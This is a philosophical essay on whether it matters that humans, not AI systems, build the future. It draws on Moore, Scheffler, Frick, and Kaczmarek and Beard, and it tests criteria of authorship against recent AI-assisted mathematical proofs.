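The impersonal claim depends on whether something can be good without being good for anyone, not on whether humanity can do well or badly. Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore disagreed about this. Sidgwick wrote that no one would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Moore quotes this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replies that he does think it rational. He imagines two worlds that nobody has ever lived in or ever could. One has the most beautiful mountains, rivers and sunsets possible, and the other is simply a heap of filth. Moore thinks it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to help produce it if we could do nothing more useful.

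One problem is that a reader has to picture the two worlds to compare them. This makes the reader a kind of spectator, and a preference for mountains over filth may be only a preference about what to look at.

The defender of authorship doesn't need to win this argument, because the human-built future is full of people. Sidgwick's initial restriction doesn't exclude authorship. He allowed that the ultimate good might include the "Perfection, or Excellence of Human Existence" as well as happiness, and making one's own history could be part of that excellence. He ruled this out only later, when he argued that pleasure is the only thing good for its own sake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), Sidgwick based that conclusion partly on the premise that a world without pleasure would contain nothing good.

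Moore replied that even if pleasure is necessary for anything to be good, other things can also make a world better. He thought a whole can be worth more than the sum of what its parts would be worth alone, and called this the principle of organic unities. Suppose the happy lives in each matched future are worth 100, and a history of human effort would be worth 0 if nobody ever enjoyed anything. Happy people living in a world that humans made might still be worth 105. Moore later came to think that nothing is good unless there is some pleasure in it, and a defender of authorship can agree. But the principle only allows for the extra 5, so someone can consistently accept it and still think the whole is worth exactly 100.

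Some philosophers say that "good for someone" means "good, and located in their life". If humanity's history counts as its life, then whatever makes that history better is good for humanity, and saying that something is good impersonally is nearly equivalent to saying that it is good for the group. Lee points out that we would still need to know which things have lives.

### The chain of lights

Knutzen raises an objection to his own view that progress in science could matter without making anyone better off. He imagines people passing lights from one to another until they form a pattern that would look beautiful from space. Nobody will ever see it from space, and the people holding the lights gain nothing from it. Moore would presumably have to say that the pattern was worth a little, since it is beautiful. Knutzen thinks it would be pointless, and he worries that a long history of scientific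 progress might be the same kind of pattern, spread out over time instead of space.

Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lights, aims at something worth having and is a collective achievement. People find meaning in taking part in it, and even those who don't take part can identify with it and want it to succeed. He suggests that not every participant has to find the work meaningful, as long as enough of them do.

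A welfarist could accept all these differences but say that they only make science good for the individuals who take part in it or care about it. Wiland's espresso machine example suggests the reply that people may have to care about science for its progress to have impersonal value, even though that value doesn't consist of their caring. Science would then meet a condition for impersonal value that the lights don't.

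This answer is coherent, but it doesn't favour human authorship as clearly as Knutzen's reply might suggest. If AI does the research, science still has a worthwhile aim, and people can still identify with it and hope for its success. But they lose the chance to take part and a share in the achievement. A defender of human authorship must therefore argue that human participation makes the history better, beyond what it does for the participants.

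### A cathedral in three versions

Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248. Their successors gave up in the sixteenth century, leaving a crane that stood on the unfinished south tower for about three hundred years. Work resumed in 1842, with the help of a medieval drawing of the west front, and other builders finished the cathedral in 1880.

A simple case is a cathedral that one generation begins and a later one finishes. In a second version of the case, machines finish it on the same day, from the same drawing and with the same stone. The people who would have built it spend those years on other work that is just as good for them.

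If the experience requirement is right, nothing that happened in 1880 could be good or bad for a mason who died in 1270. If it is wrong, it may have been good for him that the cathedral he worked on was eventually finished. But the machines finish it too, so he loses nothing unless he also wanted people to do it, and he probably never considered any alternative to people.

Beverley and Hurley doubt that a person's welfare can change after death. They imagine Jessica, an early campaigner for women's rights who is jailed for trying to hold a rally and dies having achieved little. Later, more successful activists remember her struggle as a milestone. Beverley and Hurley look for the value of what she did in the flourishing of the group, since it came too late to benefit her. The mason's work might likewise have been good for a group he belonged to, even if he gained nothing from it.

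The obvious group is the cathedral workshop, which had a master mason, a plan and a way of making decisions, like the organized groups Takahashi has in mind. If its goal was only that Cologne have a cathedral, the machines satisfy that goal as well as human builders would. But if achievement is good for groups, the workshop gains something by finishing the cathedral itself that it doesn't gain when machines finish it. So the group claim is fairly plausible for the workshop.

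This becomes less plausible given the three-hundred-year gap. There may have been one workshop whose existence was interrupted, like Ian's, or there may have been two, in which case the medieval one ceased to exist long before it could benefit from anything that happened in 1880. Humanity existed throughout, but nobody has ever directed it as a master mason directs a workshop.

The impersonal claim avoids these difficulties. Someone who makes it doesn't have to believe that the dead can benefit or that the workshop survived, only that a history in which people finish what earlier people began is better than one in which machines finish it. But they can't name anyone for whom the machine-finished cathedral is worse, and a person who finds this intolerable will probably remain a welfarist.

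Even those who accept the sacrifice may not think human labour is what matters. Suppose prisoners had finished the cathedral in 1880, cutting each stone to measure without knowing or caring what it was for. Humans would have done all the work, but their part would have been much like holding a light in Knutzen's chain. If this seems no better than leaving the work to machines, the value must depend on people understanding the old plan and choosing to carry it out. The citizens of Cologne might then preserve much of that value by finding the drawing, arguing about whether to follow it, and telling the machines to build.

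## Whether present lives depend for their meaning on humans continuing the work

A mason who worked on Cologne Cathedral and died in 1270 never learned what became of it. Many people today are also doing work that others will have to finish. If their lives have less meaning when no human continues that work, then it matters to people alive now whether humans build the future.

If present lives depend for their meaning on humans continuing the work, even a welfarist would have a reason to prefer the human-built future. The people who live before AI takes over are the same in both matched futures, and they do and feel the same things. But if what happens after their deaths makes their lives worse in one future, the two futures aren't equal in welfare. It is also hard to see how anyone could compensate people who have been dead for a century.

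### An asteroid and a world without children

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler made the best-known argument that our lives depend on our successors. His lectures on the subject became the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "afterlife" he means other people living on after we die. In *The Afterlife* (2012), Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live a normal life span but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death.

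Scheffler thinks people would be dismayed to learn that an asteroid would wipe out humanity after their own deaths, and many of their projects would seem less worth pursuing. Few would shrug it off because they would be dead by then, and they wouldn't weigh the end of love and friendship against the end of torture and genocide to decide whether it was good news. His main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and its value lies mostly in helping large numbers of people over a long time, so the asteroid would remove most of the reason to look for one. Yet researchers cheerfully work towards cures they don't expect to live to see. Scheffler concludes that, in this respect, the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own.

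Some of the dismay would be grief for friends and children who die young. To set that grief aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can still live a normal life span, but people become so apathetic that the government opens national porn shops to keep up their interest in sex. Scheffler admits that this is speculation but finds the general picture plausible. He suggests that our idea of a good life assumes that we belong to a chain of generations, so even reading *The Catcher in the Rye* might offer less to the last people on Earth.

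He explains these reactions partly by our wish to preserve what we value. Knutzen distinguishes this wish from the wish for progress. One way to preserve things beyond our own lifetimes is to join a tradition and become one of its custodians. People also want to feel at home in the future. If their friends or their community will live on, the future seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

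### The same story with AI

Now suppose there is no asteroid and people keep having children. Thirty days after your death, AI systems take over medicine, science and the building of institutions. They do all of it well, and people flourish for thousands of years. Much less would lose its point than in James's novel:

| Present activity | If no more children are born | If people flourish but AI does the work |
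|---|---|---|
| Looking for a cancer cure | Soon there are no patients to help | Patients get a cure, perhaps without your help |
| Writing a novel | Readers die out | Readers remain |
| Raising a child | There are no children to raise | Children still need parents |
| Training young physicists | There are no students | Students can learn physics but won't advance it |
| Keeping up a village festival | It ends with the last villagers | Villagers can continue it |

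In the asteroid story the cancer researcher's goal becomes unreachable, whereas here somebody will reach it but may not need her. Suppose a cancer kills 50,000 people a year, and AI will cure it in 2045. If her results allow AI to find the cure a year earlier, she will have saved about 50,000 lives. If AI starts from scratch, she may have saved nobody. But she would be in the same position if a better human laboratory were going to find the cure in 2045 without her, so her work may lose its point because it is redundant, not because her successors aren't human.

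In *Why should we care if humans die out?*, Sinclair (2020) distinguishes projects like medical research, whose goals people may reach only later, from practices like philosophy and sport, which give lives meaning as part of an enterprise that spans generations. He also mentions activities that pass on wisdom and traditions. A doctor can care about all of these if she wants to cure her patients' disease, sees herself as one in a long line of doctors, and hopes her students will become good doctors.

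AI can find the cure a medical researcher is working towards, but it is less clear that it can provide her with successors. A medical tradition may need people to practise it, just as the dialects of Val Camonica need people to speak them.

But medicine isn't much like a dialect, because it exists mainly to make people well, and it would be odd for a doctor to regret that nobody needed doctors any more. Science is somewhere in between, because a physicist may want people both to understand the universe and to keep investigating it. The same is true of building institutions, because a reformer may want both just laws and citizens who argue about what justice requires. The takeover therefore threatens the meaning of present lives most where people value the activity itself and expect others to continue it.

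Human successors might continue part of the work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents generate and criticise hypotheses, virtual research councils allocate money and automated laboratories run the experiments. Humans set social objectives, help to interpret the results and govern the system. A physicist who mainly loves explaining things could see these people as her heirs, while one who loves building instruments might feel that nobody had taken her place.

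### Would artificial successors do?

Scheffler discusses a case similar to the AI variant when he considers a selfish explanation for the despair in James's novel. The explanation is that the youngest people will have nobody to look after them in old age, which might make them less willing to look after their own elders. He replies that even if thoughtfully programmed robots could look after them, the young would still regard the end of humanity as a catastrophe. This suggests that people want successors as well as care. But people in the AI-built future do have human successors, who just don't do certain kinds of work.

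In a footnote, Scheffler asks whether a new species of nonhuman persons would console us if humans were about to disappear. He thinks it might, depending on what the species was like and how its history was related to ours. But he doubts that the species' existence would seem as good as human survival, partly because people would not feel at home in its world. Danaher is more optimistic, arguing that creating "artificial offspring", such as intelligent robots, could make present lives more meaningful because these beings could provide the collective afterlife that Scheffler thinks we need.

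If Danaher is right, a physicist has little reason to mind that her successors are artificial, though she may still mind a little if Scheffler is right. She can imagine living in 2300 and having plenty of human company, but she would have no colleagues unless she counted the AI as colleagues.

It also matters why we care about future people. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, takes Scheffler to mean that our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to humanity's later well-being. Metz thinks our attachment to humanity matters instead. A grandmother can be attached to her grandchildren without having any part in their careers, and she needn't feel her life has less meaning because they don't need her advice. On Metz's view, people today could care about their descendants without minding that AI had built the future they live in. On the view he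 attributes to Scheffler, people today have more to worry about, because AI might make their contributions unnecessary.

### Frick on the value of humanity

Johann Frick thinks that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that this gives us a reason to ensure its survival. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he imagines generations that never overlap, as in Masny's mayfly example. Humans survive, but they lose their sense of history, cultural traditions, and the relationships between parents and children. Kaczmarek and Beard quote this case in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* to show that Frick cares about more than how long the species lasts.

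The AI-built future keeps most of this, since people still grow up with parents and can study their past. Suppose we add AI to Frick's example, with robots that raise each new generation and teach it everything about the one before. The children would regain a sense of history, and perhaps some traditions, but they would never know their parents. This suggests that AI can pass knowledge from one generation to the next but can't replace every relationship between them.

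If relationships between scientists and their students are also part of what makes humanity valuable, Frick's view gives some support to the human-built future. But science is only one tradition among many, and people in the AI-built future could have closer ties of other kinds. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* denies that humanity has value beyond the welfare of future lives. One worry is that such a value might sometimes require people to live worse lives for humanity's sake. The matched futures don't raise this problem, because people live equally well in both.

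### How much would be lost?

Scheffler's imagined cases are mainly about how people would react, and people might react badly without good reason. He recognises this and separates the claim that we would lose confidence in many activities if we expected humanity to end from the claim that those activities really would be less valuable. He suggests that most of us implicitly accept both. If we were offered a drug that made us falsely believe humanity would continue, we would not think it as good as making humanity continue. This shows that we want humanity to continue and not only to believe that it will, but we could still be wrong about how much our activities depend on it. Scheffler thinks cancer research clearly would lose value, but he is less certain about intellectual work.

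Susan Wolf, a commentator in Scheffler's book, doubts that the last generation should despair. Both discuss Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have had a point if the end were coming soon after his death. According to the review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wolf thinks Alvy should do his homework even then. People would be shaken at first, but they could "snap out of it" and go on creating beauty, gaining wisdom and helping each other.

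People could do these things in the AI-built future too, and for much longer. But they might have less reason to help each other. In James's dying world, somebody still has to nurse the sick and cook for the old. If AI did all of this better, people could be less needed than in a world with no future. So although the asteroid is worse, Wolf's response to it doesn't fully resolve the worry about AI.

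Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, argued that the significance of what we do doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts, and that we should judge our efforts by reasonable standards instead of demanding that their effects last forever. A nurse who relieved a soldier's pain in 1916 did something worthwhile, whatever happened later. By the same reasoning, her work is no less worthwhile if AI can relieve pain better in 2100, because that AI was not available to help the soldier in 1916.

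Trisel's point is less helpful to someone partway through a long project. An architect who has spent ten years on a hospital's foundations can't easily tell herself they were worth building even if the hospital is never finished. But AI could finish it. Trisel's argument covers efforts that did good at the time, and AI can complete many of those that still need finishing. The remaining concern is mostly the wish for other humans to continue the practice.

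Gray (2017), in *Scheffler’s “Afterlife Conjecture” is Not That Compelling*, argues that life could still have plenty of value and meaning even in Scheffler's scenarios. But what people valued might change, which can be painful for those who have built their lives around something. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, criticises the common reply that people who lose their work to AI can find meaning elsewhere, because he thinks it ignores how deeply meaning is embedded in people's lives. A fifty-year-old surgeon can't simply replace surgery with pottery. But a child born after AI takes over surgery would never have built a life around it, so this loss may fall mainly on the generations who live through the change.

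Scheffler says that people can accept the eventual end of humanity as long as it survives for a long and indefinite period after their own deaths. He isn't sure we have a reason for this, and suspects we simply can't grasp such remote events. People may feel the same way about the end of human science. A biologist who would be upset to learn that AI will replace her students might not mind at all learning that it will replace biologists in five thousand years. If so, she needs humans to keep doing the work only for long enough that she can see herself as part of something that continues.

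### Sacrifices in the past

Besides needing future generations in the way Scheffler describes, we may have obligations to past ones. Some moral views imply that humanity could unanimously choose extinction without wronging anyone, because everyone alive would have agreed and nobody else would exist to be wronged. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that this choice would wrong our ancestors, who sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for posterity.

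Kaczmarek and Beard call their view the Unfinished Business Account, which is distinct from Knutzen's argument about unfinished projects. It holds that when someone makes a great sacrifice that was not their duty, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs them by failing to promote that good. For example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff drinks heavily after the operation and dies within four months. Kaczmarek and Beard think Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting his sacrifice.

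The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns criticises this argument in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021). She says it is unclear what would count as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. She also denies that we betray our ancestors' trust, since we never agreed to anything with them. She thinks her neighbours would not betray her trust if she gave them a million dollars, hoping they would save it for their children's education, and they spent it on a new kitchen.

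Kaczmarek and Beard reply that they would, though perhaps with good enough reason. The trust they have in mind needs no agreement, because it is only an expectation that beneficiaries will respond to moral reasons. They also argue that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so there need not be a point at which it becomes worthwhile. Whether anyone has a duty to make it more worthwhile depends partly on how much they would have to give up, and nobody has to accept a greater sacrifice than the original one.

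Finneron-Burns's other main criticism is that the argument assumes people can benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard admit this, but point out that most people think creating a miserable life can harm the person who lives it. They add that we are grateful to people like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who helped avert a nuclear war during a false alarm, even though many of us would never have been born if the war had happened. In any case, they say, the duty is owed to the people who made the sacrifices, not to people who might come to exist.

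This disagreement matters less for the matched futures, because many people live good lives in both. The question is whether AI could make past sacrifices as worthwhile as human successors could. Jesse Lazear, an American army doctor, died of yellow fever in Cuba in 1900 while investigating whether mosquitoes spread it. If AI eradicated the disease using what he and his colleagues discovered, it would make his sacrifice more worthwhile. If humans would take fifty years longer to eradicate it, Kaczmarek and Beard's argument would even count in favour of letting AI do it. When AI and humans would do equally well, as in the matched futures, Lazear seems to have no complaint either way.

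He might have one if AI eradicated yellow fever by a method that owed nothing to his research. His work would already have saved many lives but would play no part in the final success. But human scientists could also replace his methods with better ones, so the problem is again redundancy, not AI.

Sacrifices for self-government are harder for AI to honour. Emily Davison, a British campaigner for women's right to vote, went on hunger strike in prison and died in 1913 after stepping in front of the king's horse at the Derby. She wanted women to have a share in governing, which AI can't give them by governing well. But Kaczmarek and Beard say that a sacrifice binds us through the reasons it creates, not through the wishes of the person who made it. If equally good government by AI is just as valuable as self-government, handing over power doesn't waste what Davison did, even if it would have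 dismayed her. If self-government is better, people who carelessly give it up lose something themselves and may wrong her too.

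## Where human authorship ends when AI does the work

People who regret that AI might finish what humans began assume that the finishing would not be humanity's own work. Someone could reply that it would be, because humans made the AI:

1. Humans made the AI systems.
2. Whoever makes a maker also makes whatever that maker produces.
3. So humans make everything that AI produces.

If this argument works, humans built both of the matched futures, and authorship gives no reason to prefer either.

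### Parents, teachers and patrons

The second premise doesn't hold for most makers we know. Leopold Mozart was Wolfgang's father and first teacher, but he didn't compose *Don Giovanni*. If having a son who composed it made Leopold its author, then his own parents would be its authors too, and so on back to the first humans, who would have authored everything their descendants made.

Nadia Boulanger taught Aaron Copland and Philip Glass and influenced what they wrote, but nobody lists their music among her works. Patrons have no better claim to authorship. Michelangelo would not have painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel without Pope Julius II, who chose him, paid him and asked for the twelve apostles, but Julius isn't its author. Michelangelo later claimed that he told the pope the apostles would turn out a poor thing, and that the pope then let him do as he liked.

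Making AI isn't enough to make humans authors of its work, whether AI is more like a child or more like a telescope. A defender of the argument could answer that children, pupils and painters have wills of their own, while AI is only a tool, and we do credit people with what they do with tools. But that credit goes to the person who uses the tool, not the person who invented it. We credit Galileo with discovering four moons of Jupiter through a telescope, not Hans Lippershey, who applied for a patent on the telescope in 1608. So we have to look at what people do while the AI is working.

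### Can AI discover anything?

If AI can't make discoveries, humans may be the only candidates for the credit. Some philosophers think a discoverer must be competent in the field, aware of the limits of that competence, or broadly knowledgeable. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* uses two examples to show the appeal of this view. In 1974, farmers digging a well in China hit fragments of the Terracotta Army, but we don't usually say they made a scientific discovery. Palaeontologists clearly did make one in 2004, when they found a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals after searching the Canadian Arctic for years.

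Duede and Friedman's counterexample is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who was a second-year doctoral student in 1967 when she noticed odd "scruff" on the chart from a radio telescope. She learned only later what it meant, yet she discovered the pulsar. They conclude that a discoverer is someone, or something, whose work reveals a gap in knowledge or bridges one.

Duede and Friedman say that AI systems can make discoveries. In one of their cases, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin without knowing what will come next, using as few bins as possible. Researchers had a language model write rules for choosing the bin. A second program scored each rule, and the best ones went back to the model for improvement, for about a million rounds. The result was a new rule that packs bins tightly, but not so tightly that it leaves small, useless gaps.

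This may give the system too much credit. On their account, the farmers discovered nothing because they exposed the fragments only by accident, so a discovery has to be a success and not just a lucky find. But the researchers chose the bin-packing problem and wrote the program that determined what counted as success, so one could say that both the attempt and the success were theirs.

Duede and Friedman add that an AI can make a discovery without being a candidate for a prize. If so, there can be discoveries for which nobody deserves much praise. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm described this possibility in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). Philosophers already worried about responsibility gaps, in which an AI causes harm and nobody deserves the blame. In an achievement gap, the outcome is good, but the people involved did too little for it to count as their achievement.

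A gap in responsibility is more troubling than a gap in achievement. The victim of an accident can demand that somebody answer for it, but nobody is wronged when there is no one to congratulate for a success. A perfectionist will still mind, because an excellent result that is nobody's achievement lacks part of what made such results valuable. How much of that value is missing depends on how much the people did, and there are at least five ways to judge that.

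### Five tests

People who author a project usually set its goal. In August 2026 Anthropic described how a member of its staff had told its AI model Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Proving it would show mathematicians how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Claude failed, but it unexpectedly proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros are where Riemann thought, up from 41.6 per cent. A person set the goal that started this work, but the work achieved something else, so a person can set a goal without being the author of what follows.

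The second test, who met the difficulty, is hard to apply because AI systems start from what people have already done. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move, rumours about the proof's origins were already circulating among mathematicians. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and a colleague, Levent Alpöge, had made. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces their work to a programme started by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports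 that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result than OpenAI's in November.

A similar question came up over OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The committee of experts that reviewed the proof found that it didn't properly credit the earlier work it rests on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The missing credit is unfair to the people who did that work, but the proof's reliance on them is good news for collective authorship, because the more an AI's proof draws on earlier human work, the larger humanity's share in it.

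Third, authors can normally correct their work. Much of the new mathematics comes with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Douglas and colleagues say the hard question is then whether the theorem proved is the one announced. They thought the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. People could still say what the result had to be, though they no longer checked each step. That gave them some control, but finding a mistake in a work doesn't make someone its author.

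The fourth test is whether people understand the result. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment, and say that scientists wouldn't be satisfied with it. They draw on the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who say that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. Krenn's AI programs have designed physics experiments that no human could find, and working out why a design succeeded usually took weeks. His team later built Theseus, a program that presents its designs as simple graphs, which physicists can often understand at once and apply to other problems.

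People can later come to understand work that they didn't understand when the AI finished it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that human experts have since come to understand. But understanding the proof doesn't make the experts its authors, just as understanding every line of *Middlemarch* doesn't make a reader its author.

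Finally, somebody has to answer for the work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. People had to take responsibility for the retractions, since a model can't retract a paper in its own name.

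Yet a proof may have nobody to answer for it. In December 2026 the mathematicians Bhargav Bhatt and János Kollár posted about 4.5 million lines of Lean code that an anonymous person had sent them. The code is for a proof about resolution of singularities, which means smoothing out the sharp points of geometric shapes. In *Resolutions*, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) claim no mathematical contribution and don't guarantee the explanations that a language model wrote from the code. They don't say whether AI wrote the proof. If the code passes every check, the theorem is true whoever sent it. But no program can check that a new constitution or vaccine will work, and people would want to know whom to ask if it didn't.

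Some scientists told Duede and Friedman that a discoverer needs the standing to present a finding to other scientists. Duede and Friedman reply that an outsider everybody ignored could still make a discovery. That seems right, but the outsider could have explained and defended her claim if anyone had asked.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he set himself and Claude to work combining two quite different ideas from a toy version of the problem, and guided them to the right setting for imitating it. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him.

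Alpöge gives one example. In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a sister version of the hypothesis using multiplicity, which counts a zero more than once if a curve only touches the axis there, as the graph of *x*² does at 0. Multiplicity is hard to find among whole numbers because detecting it requires something like differentiation, and nobody can differentiate a whole number. The ideas from the toy version led "us", as Alpöge puts it, to try a chain of constructions called theta lifts, each of which would serve the same purpose as multiplicity. Claude suggested how long the chain should be: √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand links for numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish his fellow mathematicians.

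Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, which may incline him to praise it, but he is also giving away credit that most mathematicians would love to have. Others divide the credit differently. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) congratulates Alpöge on "this achievement" and doesn't mention Claude. Breitner, who wrote one of the programs that checked the proof, calls it "AI-written" in *Riemann con leche* (2026). In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Marcus stresses that Alpöge guided the AI for months and thinks it couldn't have succeeded alone. But Alpöge hadn't succeeded alone either, so even if Marcus is right, that doesn't tell us how to divide the credit.

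These descriptions are compatible if they are based on different criteria. Alpöge chose the approach and is responsible for the result, while Claude seems to have done much of the hardest work.

People had the most trouble passing the test of understanding. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". By 22 November the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide with three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements and doesn't fully prove any of them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that a group at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted three days later a version of the Lean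 proof in about 76,000 lines. At 500 lines a day, the original would take 93 years to read and the short version about five months.

### The tests applied

In other results of the year, AI found the proofs and human experts worked to understand them. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese column, reports that OpenAI assigned separate teams of outside experts to this and two other discoveries, to understand each proof, explain it readably and check which earlier work it used. In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain tasks. Its system, which ran an Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, wrote that month that human experts had gone through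 the proof and understood it.

Google DeepMind's AI agents have worked more closely with experts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried one system, AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Gómez-Serrano thought a specialist might have got any one of the results with a few months' work. That makes AlphaEvolve a little like a calculator, which Duede and Friedman don't count as a discoverer because it only speeds up the search for answers that people could in principle find. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that agents guided by experts had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption.

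| Result | Who set the goal | Who did the new difficult work | Who could correct it | Do people understand it? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills | Humans, in a famous prize problem | AI, building on human work it didn't properly credit | The committee, which wrote stronger tests | Experts plan meetings to help | OpenAI |
| Local smoothing | Humans, in 1991 | AI | Outside experts | Experts are to explain it | OpenAI |
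| Aaronson–Ambainis | Humans | AI | Experts who read the proof | Yes | Physical Superintelligence |
| AlphaEvolve's 67 problems | Mathematicians | AI, with human prompting | The mathematicians | It varies by problem | The mathematicians |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, with Alpöge choosing the approach | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude ahead near the end | Alpöge and those who checked the proof | Not yet fully | Alpöge |

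Humans set the goal in every row, and AI did most of the new difficult work in nearly all of them. Humanity can therefore claim these results if authorship means choosing the direction, but only part of them if it means doing the work.

### Degrees or a threshold

We could try to combine the tests by scoring the human share in a proof from 0 to 1 on each one. People set the goal (1), did none of the new difficult work (0), could correct some mistakes (0.5), understand the proof (1) and answer for it (1). The average is 0.7, which makes the proof mostly human. But if we think each test is essential and multiply the scores, the result is 0. Averaging lets authorship fade gradually, while multiplying ends it as soon as people fail one test completely.

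Authorship seems to require doing some of the difficult thinking, but not most of the labour. A celebrity whose memoirs are ghostwritten may have wanted the book, understand all of it, be able to change any sentence and be legally responsible for it. She would score well on an average of these criteria, but most people would say that she didn't write the book. An architect may lay none of the bricks in a cathedral and still be its author, because he did the difficult work of designing it. The US Copyright Office took a similar position in 2025, when it concluded that people who only write prompts for an AI system don't control the result closely enough to be its authors.

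This suggests that each work has a threshold for human authorship, with degrees of authorship above it. Alpöge is probably above the threshold, because finding the right setting was a hard part of the problem. Someone who only typed "prove the Riemann hypothesis" would be below it.

Human authorship of a history can still fade gradually, because a history contains many works. Suppose humans meet the threshold for authorship in 90 of the 100 most important scientific results of one decade, 50 in the next and 10 in the one after that. Humanity would not stop being the author of its science in any particular year. Because people disagree about where the threshold is, they may not agree that human authorship is ending until it is nearly gone.

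### When AI also proposes the goals

The famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had asked, in one case 167 years earlier. Mathematicians will need new questions, and AI can supply those too. Krenn and Champion want to build machines that are interested in exploring the universe for their own reasons, but don't yet know how. In one of Krenn's projects, more than a hundred research group leaders helped rate over four thousand AI-generated research ideas. His team still can't explain what makes an idea interesting, so for now an AI that proposes goals has to rely on human taste to sort them.

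It isn't obviously a problem if an AI suggests a goal. People get most of their goals from parents, teachers and friends, and the goals are still theirs if they see the point of them and could have refused. Michelangelo suggested the new plan for the Sistine Chapel ceiling, but Pope Julius II was still its patron.

Human authorship is more at risk when people choose from a list an AI has made. Suppose an AI generates 1,000 possible projects for the next century and shows a world assembly the best ten. The assembly debates them for a year and freely picks one, but the AI has already rejected 990 others, and the assembly may never know what they were. The assembly would have more say if it could look through the rejected projects, add its own and send the whole list back. It could also set the broad aims, such as ending malaria, and let the AI propose the research questions, as a patient decides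 that she wants to walk again and the surgeon suggests the operation.

This works only while people can understand what the AI suggests. Krenn and Champion report that psychologists usually explain interest in an idea by its being new and complex and by people feeling they could understand it. An AI much cleverer than any human might propose projects that people don't feel they could understand. They could still vote for those projects, but they wouldn't know what they were agreeing to.

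## What people prefer: evidence on human-made and AI-made achievements

The question of whether humanity can claim the proofs that AI finds is important only if it matters whose proofs they are. Philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions to decide whether it does. Knutzen, who proposed that a group's history can be meaningful apart from its members' lives, thought someone should find out how many people care about this kind of meaning.

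The most direct test would be to describe the matched futures to many people and ask which is better. Nobody appears to have published such a study. Researchers have instead asked about poems, pictures, careers and rules, which only partly resemble the matched futures.

### What a direct study would need

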